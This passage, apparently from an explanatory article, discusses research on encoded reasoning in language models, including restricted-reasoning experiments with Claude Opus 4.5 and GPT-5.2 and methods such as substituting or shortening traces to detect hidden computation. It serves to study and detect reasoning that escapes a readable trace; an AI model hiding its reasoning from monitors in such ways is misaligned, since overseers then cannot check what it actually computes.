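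*Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* also describes experiments in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to reason under restrictions, such as writing only numbers. The experimenters removed any text that broke the rules, and both models still did better than with no reasoning. This doesn't show how much of the reasoning happened internally, since a string of numbers can contain intermediate results. According to the post, deleting tokens partway through also probably disturbed the models in ways unrelated to the restriction, and the substitution test has the same problem.

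Detecting internal computation requires changing more than the wording of the trace. An experimenter can replace the trace with irrelevant text of the same length, as Liu and colleagues do for their substantivity score, or shorten it while keeping every stated step. If a model does much worse with the shortened trace, it may have been using the extra tokens to compute.
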